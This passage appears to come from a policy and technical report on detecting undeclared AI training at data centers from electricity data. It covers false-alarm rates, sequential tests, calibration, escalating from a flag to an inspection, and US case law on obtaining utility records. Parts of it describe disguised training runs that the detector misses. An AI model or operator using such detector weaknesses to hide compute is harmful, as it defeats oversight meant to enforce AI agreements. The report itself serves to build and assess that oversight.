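A 1% false alarm rate over 288 five-minute windows would produce about three false alarms a day at each site, or about 3,800 a day across all 1,325 sites. Each innocent site would have a 94% chance of at least one false alarm on any given day.

One remedy is a stricter threshold for each window. Keeping false alarms to 0.1% per site per day would require a threshold that only one innocent window in 288,000 exceeds. The verifier would need about 1,000 days of innocent recordings from a site to see one such window. A strict threshold would also miss a site that looks mildly suspicious all day.

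Another way to reduce false alarms is to wait for several flagged windows close together, as Kimpson's three-of-five rule does at the chip. If the windows were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false flag, at least three of five would be flagged falsely about 0.1% of the time. But the five-second windows started one second apart, so a single disturbance could affect several, and the rule has to be tested on real recordings. Kimpson tried rules from two of three to five of five, and each caught all 188 hidden training episodes. None raised more than two false alarms while the chip was writing answers, or more than four while it was idle.

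Monitoring thousands of chips creates a similar problem. At a site with 10,000 chips doing only inference, a 3.06% false-alarm rate would flag about 306 chips, so the verifier would have to judge the total instead of following up each flag. If errors on different chips were independent, the total would rarely differ from 306 by more than about 50, and switching 1,000 of the chips to training would raise it to about 1,260. But the errors may well be correlated, because chips in one service do the same work, and a classifier that mislabels that work as training could flag all of them.

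### Adding up evidence over a day

For a whole building, *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* uses a sequential test, which combines the evidence from each window and can raise an alarm at any time. The software compares each window's score with the scores of 5,000 simulated innocent windows and calculates a p-value. It then converts the p-value into a multiplier:

e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

A running total starts at 1, and after each window the software multiplies it by that window's value of e. A window that scores higher than all 5,000 innocent windows multiplies the total by 35. A window that ranks at the top 1% mark multiplies it by 5, one at the top 25% mark leaves it unchanged, and the least suspicious windows halve it. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000.

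At an innocent site, every p-value is about equally likely and the formula's average multiplier is 1, so the total behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever reaching $1,000, however long the game lasts. The verifier can therefore watch indefinitely and stop at any point without exceeding a 0.1% false-alarm rate. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows how simulation can lower the alarm level for a related test without exceeding its target false-alarm rate.

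Two consecutive windows that score higher than every innocent window bring the total to about 1,250, so an obvious training run can set off the alarm in ten minutes. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated 2,000 innocent days and got three false alarms, a rate of 0.15% (95% interval 0.05% to 0.44%). A simpler rule, which counted flagged windows and tested whether an innocent site would plausibly have that many, gave two false alarms, but it caught fewer training runs and requires the verifier to fix the observation time in advance.

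Disguised runs take longer to detect. Against the most effective disguise in the study, the sequential test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. For 25 of the 200 runs, the test's running total did not tend to grow, so longer monitoring would not have helped.

The test's starting point also matters, because at an innocent site the total typically shrinks by about 18% per window and would be around 10^-24 after a day. A violation that began the next morning would have to reverse that decline, which would take about 90 minutes for an obvious violation and much longer for a faint one. The verifier could restart the test each day, but the 0.1% chance of a false alarm would then apply to each day separately, giving about 480 false alarms a year across 1,325 sites. Raising the alarm level from 1,000 to about 480,000 would cut that to one a year. This would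 delay the alarm for an obvious run by only ten minutes, but a faint run would take about twice as long to catch.

All these guarantees assume that the windows at an innocent site are independent. Suppose a lawful site runs batch inference for an hour, and each window scores in the top 1% of innocent windows. Five such windows multiply the total by more than 3,000, so the alarm sounds after 25 minutes. Longer monitoring helps rule out random flukes, but it adds to the misleading evidence against an operator whose lawful work resembles training.

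### Weighing a miss against a false accusation

The right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a violation than to flag an innocent operator. Suppose a strict setting of the detector catches 90% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and a loose setting catches 99% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Among the 1,325 data centers, the loose setting misses 0.18 fewer violations on average and flags 11.9 more innocent sites. The loose setting is better if a miss is more than about 66 times as bad as a false flag.

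More generally, the verifier should flag a site when:

probability of a violation × cost of a miss > probability of innocence × cost of a false flag

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, acting is worthwhile at a 1% probability of unauthorized use, but if the two are equally bad, the probability must exceed 50%.

The harm from a false flag depends on what the verifier does next. A second look at the data does not affect the operator, while a wrongly ordered shutdown could cost millions. Sacramento's searches led to armed deputies coming to an innocent man's door. It makes sense to set a low threshold for taking another reading and a much higher one for inspecting.

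Operators of the same detector may also want different thresholds. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator would prefer to catch every training run, while a cloud company would accept more misses to avoid flagging its customers. Their classifier produces a probability of training, so either can move the threshold without rebuilding the software. But they gave training and other work equal weight in building it, so a score of 90% means the evidence is nine times as likely to appear if a site is training as if it is doing other work. With two violators among 1,325 sites, a site with that score has only about a 1.3% chance of being a violator.

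### Calibrating on innocent data from the same site

Thresholds set in a laboratory may not suit a particular building. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* recommends setting the threshold from recordings of the site's power use when it is known not to be training, or from artificial recordings generated from the site's own data.

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) explains that calibrating this way requires innocent recordings that come from the same conditions as later innocent operation and are separate from those used to build the detector. Even then, the promised false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration samples the verifier might have drawn, so a site with an unlucky sample could have a higher rate for as long as the verifier uses that sample.

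Kimpson's recordings show how much the choice of day can matter. The monitor flagged 9% of the windows from an idle chip on the day used to set the threshold, but only 0.1% of those recorded a day earlier. Resampling the calibration runs gave thresholds from 0.545 to 0.641, and the hidden run closest to declared work scored as low as 0.658. The monitor flagged only five of the 850 windows of declared answer-writing, each the first in a recording, so a verifier should include start-ups in the calibration data.

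Gargiulo and Kulp's extra test added no false alarms on the recordings they used to set its cutoff. When they set the cutoff on some of the recordings and tried the test on the rest, it raised the false-alarm rate by 0.6 percentage points for one version of their classifier and 2.5 points for another. An increase of 2.5 points would mean 33 more false flags among the 1,323 innocent data centers.

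### From a flag to an inspection

A verifier should begin with the cheapest and least intrusive checks and reserve inspections for the sites that remain suspicious. Each check can clear some innocent operators, but it may also clear a violator. The table tracks the 15 flags from the 1,325 data centers through these checks. Nobody has measured how well the checks work, so the clearance rates are assumptions chosen to show how the steps combine.

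| Step | Innocent sites cleared | Violators wrongly cleared | Innocent sites left | Violators left | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First flag | – | – | 13.2 | 1.98 | 13% |
| Repeat the measurement | 50% | 1% | 6.6 | 1.96 | 23% |
| Ask the operator | 60% | 10% | 2.6 | 1.76 | 40% |
| Check chip and permit records | 80% | 10% | 0.5 | 1.59 | 75% |

If the errors in the repeated measurement were independent of the first ones, the repeat would clear 99% of the flagged innocent sites and raise precision from 13% to 94%. If every false flag came from something permanent, such as a cooling system with a steady rhythm, the repeat would clear none of them. The table assumes that half the causes are temporary. A verifier can make the errors more independent by measuring in a different week, closer to the chips, or with a different kind of sensor.

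The operator may have an innocent explanation for a flag, such as a batch job or a mistake in the declaration. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, recommends starting with a simple request for clarification. It cites arms control, where permanent commissions of experts deal with ambiguities between the parties. The verifier should ask for the site's job logs as well as an explanation, and can check some of what the operator provides by re-running the declared work on trusted hardware. Kimpson and colleagues found that such re-running could greatly reduce the amount of computing an operator could hide. Because a question warns a guilty operator, the verifier should secure the meter data and any logs held by others before asking.

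Records can add more evidence than another power reading because their errors tend to have different causes. A batch job can look like training on a meter, but it doesn't affect a chip registry or a building permit. If the registry shows that a site holds only a few hundred AI chips, the site could not be running a large training job, whatever its load pattern. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that satellite images are also independent of power data. Missing records are weaker evidence, because possibly millions of AI chips have no publicly known owner.

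An inspection can settle most of the remaining cases and can be done in stages. Baker and colleagues suggest first using the ordinary methods more intensively at the suspect site, for example by sampling more chips and interviewing more staff. The International Atomic Energy Agency often responds to ambiguous findings by having a nuclear facility's physical inventory redone. This is slow and expensive, which gives operators a reason to keep good records.

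If that fails, the verifier could ask for more information from each test. Baker and colleagues would normally limit tests to a yes or no answer, to protect trade secrets, and would relax that limit step by step. People, at first the operator's own staff, could then examine the operator's declarations directly. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of the chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues also suggest partial penalties for ambiguous findings, to deter an operator from building up a serious violation out of many small, doubtful ones.

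In the table, the three checks wrongly clear about a fifth of the flagged violators. A cleared site should therefore stay under monitoring, and a later flag there should count for more than one at a site with no history.

### Error rates that nobody has measured

The sequential test's daily false-alarm rate, like the tracker's other results, comes from simulated sites. To show with 95% confidence that the rate at working data centers was below 0.1%, a verifier would need about 3,000 innocent site-days without a false alarm, which would take eight years at one site or a month at 100 sites. Using 100 sites would also give better evidence, because days at one site share the same equipment and customers.

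The chip studies also have too few non-training recordings to establish a rate that low. Rahman and Tajdari had 537, and Gargiulo and Kulp had 420. Even with no false alarms, samples of that size could not rule out a true rate of 0.6% or 0.7%.

There is also no evidence on whether errors stay independent over weeks. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated only single days, and they warn that background work lasting weeks could make a real site's false alarms more correlated. A verifier could check by recording power use at a few innocent sites for several months and seeing whether false alarms cluster.

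The studies also covered a narrow range of hardware. The chip studies tested only Nvidia chips, and both probe studies used an H200 hosted by the same company, Amodo Design. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of equipment may not hold for another, because power supplies, cooling and chip controls can produce their own regular patterns in power use.

Inspectors would have to visit a random sample of unflagged sites to estimate how many violators the detector missed, and a small sample would leave that estimate uncertain. If they visited 300 of the 1,310 unflagged data centers and found no violations, there could still be as many as 11 violators among the rest.

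## Obtaining utility records under the Fourth Amendment

Electricity records can show a verifier where a large load is and how its power use changes over time, but US officials must obtain them lawfully. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. It applies to federal, state and local officials, including the staff of city-owned utilities, but not to a privately owned utility unless that utility is acting for the government.

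Judges ask whether officials carried out a search and, if so, whether it was reasonable. If there was no search, the officials needed neither a warrant nor any particular suspicion. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime. A judge may issue one only on probable cause, meaning a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence. Courts have refused to define probable cause as a percentage, but a flag with a 13% chance of being right, like the first flags among the 1,325 data centers, would probably not justify a warrant by itself.

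### What counts as a search

Officials carry out a search when they physically intrude on someone's property to get information, as police did in *United States v. Jones* (2012) by attaching a GPS tracker to a car. They also carry out a search when they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. This test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which federal agents recorded a man's calls with a microphone on the outside of a phone booth.

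The Supreme Court applied the privacy test to a suspected grow house in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001). Federal agents parked across the street from Danny Kyllo's home in Oregon and scanned it with a thermal imager for a few minutes. The garage roof and one wall were hotter than the rest of the house and much hotter than the neighbouring homes. A judge issued a warrant based on the image, informants' tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 cannabis plants.

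The Court ruled five to four that using the imager was a search. The majority's rule covers any device "not in general public use" that reveals details of a home that officials could previously have learned only by going inside. The image was crude and showed no people, but the majority treated every detail of a home's interior as private.

The agents had obtained the electricity bills without a warrant, and the Court did not object. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether the remaining evidence, including the bills, would have justified the search warrant. The agents needed a warrant to detect the house's high energy use by measuring heat from its roof, but could get the same information from the utility without one.

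### Records that the utility already holds

The bills were treated differently because of the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), investigators had obtained a man's cheques and deposit slips from his banks. The Supreme Court ruled that the Fourth Amendment did not protect these records, because he had voluntarily exposed them to the banks' employees and taken the risk that the banks would pass them on. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), a phone company had recorded the numbers a suspect dialled from home, at the request of police who had no warrant. The Court ruled that this was not a search, because he had conveyed the numbers to the company by dialling them.

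In *United States v. McIntyre* (2011), the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Nebraska and six other states, extended this reasoning to electricity. A Nebraska investigator had smelled raw cannabis at two homes belonging to David McIntyre and asked the local power district for the electricity records of one of them. The manager insisted on a subpoena (an order to produce documents). A county attorney issued one, and the manager supplied a single sheet of records covering three years. Police cited the sheet in applying for warrants to use a thermal imager, then cited the thermal images in applying for a warrant to enter the house, where they found a cannabis farm.

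McIntyre argued that *Kyllo* protected his records because they contained the same information as a thermal image. The judges replied that how the police got the information mattered, and here they had asked a third party for its records instead of aiming unusual technology at the house. The judges also reasoned that McIntyre had "voluntarily conveyed" the information to the utility by using power.

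The sheet also showed a huge but false spike in November 2008, because that month's figure combined the readings for November and December. The court upheld the warrants because the officers had no reason to suspect the mistake. A court could also accept a verifier's evidence despite a similar error, which makes it more important to check the readings before acting on them.

In *United States v. Golden Valley Electric Association* (2012), the Ninth Circuit enforced an administrative subpoena, which an agency issues under its own statutory powers. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had demanded names, payment details and about 14 months of power records for three homes from an Alaskan cooperative with roughly 44,000 meters. The cooperative objected that its policy was to keep members' records confidential and that electricity use in Alaska fluctuates anyway. The court ruled that the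 DEA needed only a lawful investigation and a specific request for relevant records, not probable cause, and noted that such records can also clear a suspect. It also said that customers would ordinarily have no reasonable expectation of privacy in the records, because they belonged to the cooperative.

Officers have also used these subpoenas to get the records of people they did not suspect. In a case before the U.S. District Court for the District of Nebraska (2013), an officer had obtained power records for six houses, four of them neighbours' houses included only for comparison.

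The weak point in *McIntyre* is the word "voluntarily". People choose to deposit a cheque, but they have little choice about using electricity at home, and the meter records their use automatically.

### Readings every 15 minutes

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the third-party doctrine to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been. Police had obtained such records without a warrant to link Timothy Carpenter to a string of robberies. The majority reasoned that location records reveal far more than a list of dialled numbers, and that customers do not truly share them because nobody can take part in modern life without a phone. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the Fourth Amendment protects people's own papers, not a company's records about them.

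Eight weeks later, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered smart meters in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018). EFF called it the first case on whether the Fourth Amendment protects smart-meter data. Naperville, Illinois, owns its electric utility. The city had replaced old meters, which staff typically read once a month, with meters that recorded use every 15 minutes, or about 2,900 times a month. It kept the readings for up to three years. Residents could ask for a meter without a wireless transmitter, but that meter collected the same data.

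The three judges agreed that collecting the readings was a search. They thought the readings revealed at least as much as the thermal image in Kyllo, because appliances have recognisable power signatures. Police could use the readings to look for grow lights in many homes over many years, with more confidence than a thermal image would allow.

Naperville relied on the third-party doctrine, but the judges pointed out that the city itself was collecting the data, so there was no third party. Even if there had been one, they wrote, "a choice to share data imposed by fiat is no choice at all". They did not follow *McIntyre* because in that case police had obtained traditional meter readings from a utility, whereas Naperville's utility was itself collecting detailed readings.

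The city still won because the court found the search reasonable. Utility employees collected the data to run the grid, without entering anyone's home or trying to prosecute anyone. The city had also promised not to give the readings to the police without a warrant or court order. The meters also helped the city restore power faster after outages, charge prices that varied with demand, and send fewer staff to read them.

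The judges warned that their answer could change if a city took readings more often, or if the police or officials outside the utility could get the data more easily. The first warning applies to any attempt to detect the rhythm of AI training, which requires at least two readings a second, while Naperville's meters took one every 15 minutes. The second applies to Sacramento, where the utility took only hourly readings but had its analysts search them for the police.

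A third change could work in the government's favour. *Kyllo* covers only devices that are not in general public use, and the law professor Orin Kerr (2018) pointed out in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes* that the ruling might last only until smart meters become common enough. Pedroza (2023) cites a federal estimate that nearly half of American customers had one by late 2017, and by 2022 about 72% of meters were smart meters. But the judges seemed to be asking whether the public, rather than utilities, routinely uses the technology, and hardly anyone can read a neighbour's meter.

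*Naperville* is also limited as a precedent because it binds federal courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. In addition, the city had asked for the case to be dismissed at an early stage, so the judges had to assume that the residents' claims about the data were true, and nobody had to prove in court what the readings revealed.

Franklin (2021) thinks the judges understated the intrusion and suggests that a trained observer could tell which film someone had watched a year earlier. That is doubtful with 15-minute readings, which average out the second-to-second changes in a television's power as the picture changes. It is much easier to tell from such readings whether anyone was home.

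### What *Chatrie* changed

In 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Virginia. Police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which ordered Google to search its location records for phones that had been within 150 metres of the building around that time. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users. Police narrowed the list to nine, for whom Google supplied more data, and then to three, whom Google named, including Okello Chatrie.

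In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), six of the nine Supreme Court justices agreed that obtaining Chatrie's location data was a search, even though the police took only two hours of it. The Court left the appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

The government had argued that Chatrie gave up his privacy by switching on Google's Location History, which most phone users do without. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of the six, rejected this argument. She said people do not share private information with a company, in the legally relevant sense, "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

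The same reasoning extends easily to household electricity. People need power at least as much as they need a phone, and they do not use it to give the utility a log of their day. If carrying a phone does not count as sharing one's location, it is hard to see why using electricity should count as sharing one's routine, as the *McIntyre* judges assumed it does.

Kagan's opinion also helps a customer who objects to a bulk search. The government had described two hours of data as a small intrusion. She answered that officials had picked those hours from a database covering everyone's movements, and that being able to choose in hindsight increased the government's power. A utility's archive of hourly readings similarly lets officials look back at any customer on any date.

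On the other hand, the Court's holding covers only phone location records. *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law, and Kagan distinguished them because location reveals much more than bank records or dialled numbers. Electricity readings reveal less than location does, and a monthly total reveals very little. Kagan also stressed that users treat Location History as a personal journal, and nobody treats meter readings that way. This second point is weaker, because in *Carpenter* the Court protected phone company records that were not a journal either.

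Justice Neil Gorsuch, who provided the sixth vote, would ask instead whether the data was Chatrie's property. He concluded that it was, because Chatrie could edit it, delete it and exclude others from it. Utility customers can rarely do any of this with their meter readings, so Gorsuch's test would probably help them less.

Commentators have read the decision broadly. Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026) describes it as sharply limiting the third-party doctrine, and the privacy-law blog TeachPrivacy refers to the doctrine's "slow death". Justice Alito, again in dissent, complained that the majority gave no guidance on purchase histories or payment records and predicted that courts might soon require warrants for all digital surveillance. Some courts had been moving the other way. Shortly before *Chatrie*, Pennsylvania's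 highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, as the lawyer William Fallon notes.

No court appears to have applied *Chatrie* to electricity records in a published decision. Courts will most likely protect frequent readings from homes but not monthly totals. But Kagan stated that, where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies regardless of the quality or quantity of the information obtained. If a utility holds 15-minute readings, a customer could therefore argue that a monthly total is just a small extract from a protected record.

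Until an appeals court or the Supreme Court says otherwise, the older cases still bind lower federal courts in their regions. In *Golden Valley*, the Ninth Circuit repeated that its panels must follow the court's earlier rulings unless a later Supreme Court decision is "clearly irreconcilable" with them. *Chatrie* may not meet that test for power bills. If police rely on binding precedent and a court later changes the rule, prosecutors can still use the evidence under *Davis v. United States* (2011).

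### When the customer is a company

All these electricity cases concern homes, which the Fourth Amendment protects most strongly. Companies have weaker Fourth Amendment rights, and officials who regulate businesses can often act without the kind of suspicion that police need.

*Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986) is the closest case to satellite monitoring of a data center. After Dow refused the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a second inspection of its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan, the agency hired a photographer to fly over it with a mapping camera, at heights down to 1,200 feet. Dow had carefully blocked views of the plant from the ground, but the Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that photographing it from the air was not a search. The Court reasoned that the open areas of a large industrial site were more like a field than a back garden.

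The majority warned that the government might need a warrant to use highly sophisticated surveillance equipment that the public cannot generally get, "such as satellite technology", or a device that could penetrate walls to record conversations about trade secrets. The Court accepted that Dow could expect privacy inside its covered buildings.

Officials generally need a warrant to go inside a business, as the Court held in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978). A workplace-safety inspector had asked to enter the working area of an Idaho electrical and plumbing business under a statute that required no warrant, and the owner refused. The Court sided with the owner, but it held that an agency can get a warrant without evidence that a particular business has broken the law, as long as it chose the business under a general plan based on neutral criteria. A regulator could therefore get warrants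 to inspect every data center above 10 megawatts in turn, or a random sample, without a suspicious power reading from any of them.

The Court allows warrantless inspections in "closely regulated" industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), it upheld a police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard that had turned up stolen cars, and it set three conditions for such inspections. The government must have a substantial interest, warrantless inspections must be necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the statute must limit inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

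Data centers would probably not qualify as a closely regulated industry today. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognized only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, although cities have licensed them for centuries. But an industry does not need a long history of regulation to qualify. In *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the Court said it would be absurd to exclude a new and dangerous industry such as nuclear power for lacking one. Congress would have a better argument for including data centers if it first created a detailed licensing scheme based on safety.

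*Patel* also covers records that a business must keep. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand, and an owner who refused could go to jail. The Court struck the rule down because owners could not have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they complied. A law that made data centers keep power logs and show them to inspectors on the spot would have the same defect unless operators could challenge a demand before complying.

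In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the Supreme Court upheld a Federal Trade Commission order requiring salt producers to report how they were complying with an earlier order. The Court said that an agency may investigate merely because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law. An agency's subpoena or similar demand is acceptable if it is within the agency's authority, is not too indefinite, and asks for reasonably relevant information. A company that objects to a subpoena can refuse, and the agency must then persuade a judge to enforce it.

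Judges still enforce most of these subpoenas. In August 2026, less than two months after *Chatrie*, the Ninth Circuit reversed an order that had cancelled a Justice Department subpoena to a health-care company in *QueerDoc, PLLC v. DOJ* (2026). One judge dissented.

### Four ways to get electricity evidence

The table gives the likely result when an American agency uses each of four methods to look for undeclared computing in the United States.

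| Method | If the site is a home | If the site is a data center |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena for one site's monthly bills | Lawful under two appeals courts' rulings, which *Chatrie* may weaken | Lawful; close to settled |
| Bulk search of all customers | Prediction: needs a warrant if officials use frequent readings | Prediction: lawful for large loads if a statute allows it |
| Fast metering installed by the government | Prediction: needs a warrant | Open without a warrant; an inspection warrant would probably be enough |
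| Thermal satellite image | Probably needs a warrant under *Kyllo* | Prediction: not a search |

**One site's monthly bills.** Suppose the Bureau of Industry and Security thinks a warehouse contains chips diverted in breach of an export licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department subpoena power to enforce export controls, so the bureau could subpoena the warehouse's bills from the utility. A monthly bill for about 7 million kWh would show that the warehouse drew about 10 megawatts on average.

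The request easily meets the *Morton Salt* test because it covers one address and the records are plainly relevant. The operator has an even weaker privacy claim than McIntyre or the Alaskan householders, since a company's monthly bill reveals nothing about anyone's home life. Its best argument may be a confidentiality agreement with the utility. The court in *Golden Valley* said that a company's guarantee of privacy to its customers might sometimes justify resisting a subpoena, though the cooperative had shown no such agreement. An operator with one could at least ask a judge to keep the records out of public view.

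An agency that does not yet have a suspect might ask a utility for records on every customer with a large, flat load. The agency's own statute may block such a request before any constitutional question arises. In an earlier case, which the *Golden Valley* judges distinguished, the immigration service subpoenaed records on any undocumented people among the 150 families at a labour camp. The Ninth Circuit quashed the subpoena because the immigration statute did not allow demands about people the agency could not identify.

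Congress lets the Internal Revenue Service make such demands in tax cases. The agency can get records about unnamed taxpayers if it convinces a judge that they form an identifiable group, that there is a reasonable basis to think some have broken tax law, and that the information is not readily available elsewhere. It used this power to demand records from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, and in 2017 a judge narrowed the demand to larger accounts, covering about 14,000 customers. A statute on undeclared computing could use the same procedure.

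The Fourth Amendment question then depends mainly on how large a customer's load must be for the request to cover it. An average American home draws a little over one kilowatt, so a request for customers above one megawatt would include almost no homes. A court would probably uphold such a request, because the information would be about businesses, a judge could review the request in advance, and under *Morton Salt* the agency would not need to suspect anyone in particular.

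A search for clusters as small as the draft treaty's cap of 16 H100s would be much harder to defend, because officials would have to go through household readings to find them. *Naperville* and *Chatrie* both suggest that this would be a Fourth Amendment search of every home whose readings they examined, and nearly all of the occupants would be innocent.

Officials could not avoid the problem by having the utility search the records for them. The staff of a city-owned utility are government employees, and the Seventh Circuit found Naperville's program reasonable partly because the city's utility staff were not looking for crimes. A private utility that searches its records at the government's direction may count as the government's agent. Gorsuch relied on that principle in *Chatrie* when he treated Google's search of its own database as the government's search. The Sacramento court relied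 on a state statute when it ordered the utility to stop, so it did not have to settle the constitutional question.

Officials could apply for a warrant covering the whole search, but the Supreme Court has not said whether such a warrant can be valid. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, thought the later steps of the *Chatrie* warrant were invalid because the warrant let police choose which phones to examine further without stating criteria. A warrant for electricity records would be stronger if it specified the load threshold and usage pattern in advance, kept customers anonymous until they met both, and required officers to return to the judge before learning any names.

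**Fast metering.** Most utilities' customer meters record too infrequently to show training, so an agency might want its own instrument at the site. If officials went onto the operator's property to install it without consent, that physical intrusion would be a search, as in *Jones*. They would need a warrant unless data centers became a closely regulated industry. *Barlow's* suggests that an inspection warrant based on a neutral plan would be enough, though that case concerned an inspector's visit, and a meter that records for months is more intrusive.

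A meter that the utility installs on its own side of the connection at the agency's request is a harder case. The government would rely on *Smith v. Maryland*, where the phone company installed a recording device on its own premises at the police's request. The operator would answer that the list of dialed numbers in *Smith* revealed little, while two readings a second might reveal when a company was training a model, which is a trade secret. It would also cite the warning in *Dow Chemical* about devices that penetrate walls. No court appears to have decided a case like this. The government would have a good chance of winning, because the rule in *Kyllo* protects homes and the *Chatrie* majority was concerned with people's private lives. But an agency that wanted to rely on the data would be wise to get a warrant anyway.

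If the utility already has fast instruments for its own reasons, the agency could subpoena the recordings. Dominion Energy's year of records on a Virginia data center is an example. Because the utility didn't install the instruments to enforce a law, the case would be much more like *Golden Valley*. The agency could also make consent to metering a condition of a licence, though a court might ask whether the condition was reasonably related to the licence.

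Using the same instrument at a home would almost certainly require a warrant. Readings every half-second would reveal far more about the people inside than Naperville's did, and the government would be collecting them to enforce a law.

A thermal satellite image of a data center uses the technology from *Kyllo* on the kind of site in *Dow Chemical*. In *Kyllo*, the Supreme Court distinguished the two cases because an industrial complex does not have the protection of a home. In addition, much of a data center's heat comes from chillers and transformers that stand in the open, where an aircraft could photograph them.

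A court would probably decide that buying a thermal satellite image was not a search, although the Supreme Court has never ruled on satellite images. The operator's best argument is the warning about satellites in *Dow Chemical*, but that warning concerned equipment not generally available to the public. Companies such as SatVu now sell thermal images, although few people buy them. The images are also coarse, with 3.5-metre pixels, so a building 35 metres square covers only about 100 pixels. The EPA's photographs in *Dow Chemical*, when enlarged, showed wires half an inch thick.

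A thermal image of a whole town would include homes, which *Kyllo* protects. A house 12 metres square covers about 12 pixels, enough to show that its roof was unusually warm. The government might argue that commercial thermal images are now in general public use, or that it had bought an image the company took for other customers. Neither argument has been tested in a case about a home. An agency could lower the legal risk by masking residential areas before anyone examined the image.

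The Fourth Amendment often does not apply to sites outside the United States. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court ruled that it did not cover American agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. It would probably not protect a foreign company's data center in Malaysia either. The American remote-access rule largely concerns such sites, where an agency's main difficulty would be persuading a foreign government or utility to share the records.

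## State, Canadian and reporting law on electricity data

States may protect their residents more than the Fourth Amendment requires. Courts have generally let police obtain traditional utility records under the third-party doctrine, as the Congressional Research Service's *Smart Meter Data* explains, but some state legislatures have restricted access. The people who sued over Sacramento's cannabis searches won under a California statute but lost under the state constitution.

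### The Sacramento ruling

Section 8381 of California's Public Utilities Code bars publicly owned utilities from disclosing customers' smart-meter data, with narrow exceptions. SMUD, the Sacramento utility, relied on an exception in the state's public records law, which lets a utility give customer information to police for an "ongoing investigation". According to EFF's *Motion for Attorney's Fees and Costs* (2026), no court had interpreted that phrase or section 8381 before.

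Judge Shelleyanne Chang ruled on 20 November 2025 that the searches were not part of an ongoing investigation. The police had asked for data on whole zip codes at regular intervals, without a report or other evidence that a crime had occurred there. At the hearing, Chang called the program "a dragnet for all the users within a particular zip code". SMUD had drafted the request form with the words "ongoing investigation" preprinted on it, and knew that the police had only a general interest in enforcing cannabis laws.

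She also did not accept SMUD's arguments that it owned the data, that it had a First Amendment right to search it, and that its customers had consented. SMUD had pointed out that customers could opt out of smart meters, but that is a weak form of consent, since few customers could have known that the police were receiving the results.

The petitioners lost on several other points, according to the Sacramento County Superior Court's *Judgment Granting in Part and Denying in Part Peremptory Writ of Mandate* (2026). The judge found that one of the three petitioners, the Asian American Liberation Network, had not shown standing to sue. She denied all claims against the City and its police chief. She also rejected the claim that the program violated the California constitution's ban on unreasonable searches.

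EFF thinks the judge misunderstood the constitutional problem, which in its view was that SMUD searched hourly readings at the request of the police and told them what it found. The state's utility regulator, the CPUC, had once read the same constitutional provision more broadly. When narcotics officers sought information about utility customers, the CPUC concluded that the provision gave customers privacy rights, by analogy with a California Supreme Court ruling that protected lists of dialled phone numbers.

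In January 2026, Sacramento County Superior Court then issued a narrow order requiring SMUD to stop giving police customer information by zip code "in the absence of an 'ongoing investigation'" and to report within 60 days on what it had done to comply. Police can still ask about a particular suspect. They might also be able to ask once for a whole zip code after a specific crime, because the judge's finding concerned requests that were both recurring and made on the preprinted form.

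SMUD said it would "happily comply" and was grateful to be spared such labour-intensive requests. Neither side appears to have appealed. In March 2026 the petitioners' lawyers asked for about $2.09 million in fees for a case that took four years and more than 2,000 hours. SMUD had kept few of its communications with the police, so the lawyers had to subpoena other agencies to reconstruct what it had disclosed. An AI verifier's searches would be easier to audit if the law required the utility to log every request and every customer it reported.

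EFF says public utilities throughout California should now understand that they cannot disclose customer data without evidence of a particular crime. Other utilities may well follow the ruling, but a trial court's decision does not bind other California courts.

The judge's reasoning would also limit a state agency looking for undeclared AI sites. If the agency asked a city-owned utility every three months for a list of all customers with a flat load above one megawatt, it would be doing what Sacramento's police did, with a different threshold and load pattern. Section 8381 protects "customers", so a data center could probably invoke it, just as a household could. The agency would need either evidence about a particular site or a new statute authorising the search. A federal agency with a valid subpoena would be in a better position, because federal law generally overrides a state's confidentiality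 rules.

### Washington's law, and three states that disagreed

In June 1991 the treasurer of a public utility district in Clallam County, Washington, phoned a drug task force about high meter readings from a garage. Police got a warrant and found a cannabis farm there, then a second one in the next county. Mark and Pamela Maxfield were convicted. In *Matter of Maxfield* (1997), the Supreme Court of Washington vacated the convictions because the treasurer had no legal authority to disclose the records.

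The utility had weak grounds for suspicion. The electricity service was new, so there was no earlier use to compare the readings with. An inspection report, which the state required before service could start, had also said the garage would contain pottery kilns.

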